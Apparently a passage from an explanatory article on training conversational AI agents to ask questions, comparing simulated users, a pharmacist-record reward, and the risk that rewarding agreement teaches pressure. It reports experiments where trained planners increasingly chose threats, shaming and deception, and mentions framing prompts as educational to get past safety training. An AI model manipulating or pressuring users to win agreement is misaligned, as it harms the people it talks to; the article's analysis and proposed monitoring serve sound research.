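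Two studies from October 2026 compared training partners without involving people. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), models trained with GRPO on fully forthcoming users lost about 11 points when users withheld some information. Models trained with another method, STAGPO, did well in both directions, including when they were trained on less forthcoming users and tested with forthcoming ones. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with a purpose-built simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and that this held for nine other simulated users. Such tests are inexpensive to run and can reveal that a model has adapted to a single partner, but they can't detect a fault that all the simulators share.

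### Learning from real conversations

Developers can avoid simulated users if they have records of experts at work. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) presents Learn-to-Ask, a method that trains a model on recorded conversations between pharmacists and patients. At each turn, the model must write a question and decide whether to continue or stop.

The reward comes from what happened next in the record. Suppose a patient mentions a cough, and the pharmacist goes on to find out that it has lasted two weeks and comes with a fever. A language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists these two facts as the information still to be collected. If the trained model now asks how long the cough has lasted, its question scores 1. A relevant but vague question scores 0.5, and an irrelevant one scores 0. Once the pharmacist has collected everything, the right decision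 is to stop. The full reward is

$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a) + \Omega$$

where $R_a$ is the score of the question, $R_s$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop matches the record and 0 if it doesn't, $\beta$ sets how much the question counts, and $\Omega$ adjusts for format and length. If $\beta$ is 1, a precise question at the right time earns 2 before this adjustment, and the same question after the pharmacist would have stopped earns nothing.

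This turns one long problem into many short ones, since every turn has its own reward and the model never needs an answer from a user. On 400 test conversations, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's questions that hit the target precisely rose from 13% to 41%. It recognised the right moment to stop 93% of the time, up from 16%. Training it instead to imitate the pharmacist's next message lowered the share of precise questions to 8%, perhaps because that method penalises a good question asked in a different order.

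Wei and colleagues then used a larger model, trained on over 100 times as much data, in an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. In a four-week test with real users, it collected complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good by the company's standards. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those of a service run by people. This shows that a model trained without simulated users can work in practice, but the comparison is weak evidence of how much the training helped. The purchase figure compares the new model with older data from the human service, whose customers may have been different, rather than with the test's control group, which used the company's previous model. A higher purchase rate also doesn't show that patients got the right medicine.

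Records also don't show what would have followed from moves that nobody made. If no caller in the records asked about worries, and so no customer mentioned the two-year contract, the contract can't appear on the list of information to collect. Asking about worries, the caller's best question, would then score 0. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem. Their model picked up the experts' habit of finishing in three to five turns, and it would also pick up an expert's failure to ask about allergies. They suggest adding a penalty for leaving out such safety questions.

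The reward also deliberately excludes some questions. Pharmacists often ask whether a patient is pregnant, and a model rewarded for this might ask nearly everyone. Excluding the question removes that incentive, but the model also gets no credit for asking when it matters. The model practises only on conversations that a pharmacist has led until the model's turn, so the covariate shift described at the beginning remains. After asking an odd question of its own, the model may face a situation that appears in none of the records.

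### When winning agreement turns into pressure

A program that rewards agreement gives the same reward however the model obtains it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 customers agree when the model pressures them, but 30 of those cancel within a week. When the model asks about their worries instead, 50 agree and 5 of those cancel. A reward at the end of the call would favour pressure by 60 to 50. A reward a week later would favour asking by 45 to 30, but the simulation ends with the call. Simulated users who rarely complain make the problem worse, because pressure then has no bad consequences during the call either.

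Huang and colleagues tested whether planners would learn to use harmful strategies. They added some to the usual lists, such as threats in bargaining, playing down the problem in emotional support, and shaming or deception in persuasion. Over ten rounds of training, the planners chose these strategies more and more often, and their success rates often rose as they did. In one conversation about a sofa and loveseat, the seller asks for $550. The buyer calls the furniture dated, warns that the seller may end up paying movers to take it away, and buys both pieces for $420.

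The experiment shows which strategies the reward favours, but not whether an ordinary model would use them unprompted. Huang and colleagues had to present the harmful strategies as educational or experimental to get past the models' safety training. Some of the "threats" are normal bargaining, such as telling the seller to take $420 or lose the deal. But a planner that picks from a list has no other protection, so if the list includes a harmful strategy and the simulated user gives in to it, training will make that strategy more common.

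A success rate can't show this because it rises either way, and neither can ratings of proactivity. In their sales experiments, Zhang and colleagues considered the version with the highest proactivity score too aggressive. Rules against particular tactics help, such as the penalty in their simulator for callers who promise too much, but these rules cover only the tactics their designers thought of.

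Developers would learn more by counting threats, false claims and repeated requests after a refusal throughout training, not just at the end. With real users, they could also track cancellations, complaints and pledged donations that were never paid, and later ask people whether they had felt free to refuse. Before training, they could adapt Cog-Sim's test of graded arguments by repeating the same weak argument to the simulated user more and more forcefully. If the simulated user gives in, a model trained with it will learn to pressure people.

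Developers could also include customers who should refuse, such as someone for whom the new contract would cost more than the old one. A caller that is learning to find out what people need should sell less to these customers as training goes on. If its sales to them rise along with its sales to everyone else, it has learned to apply pressure.
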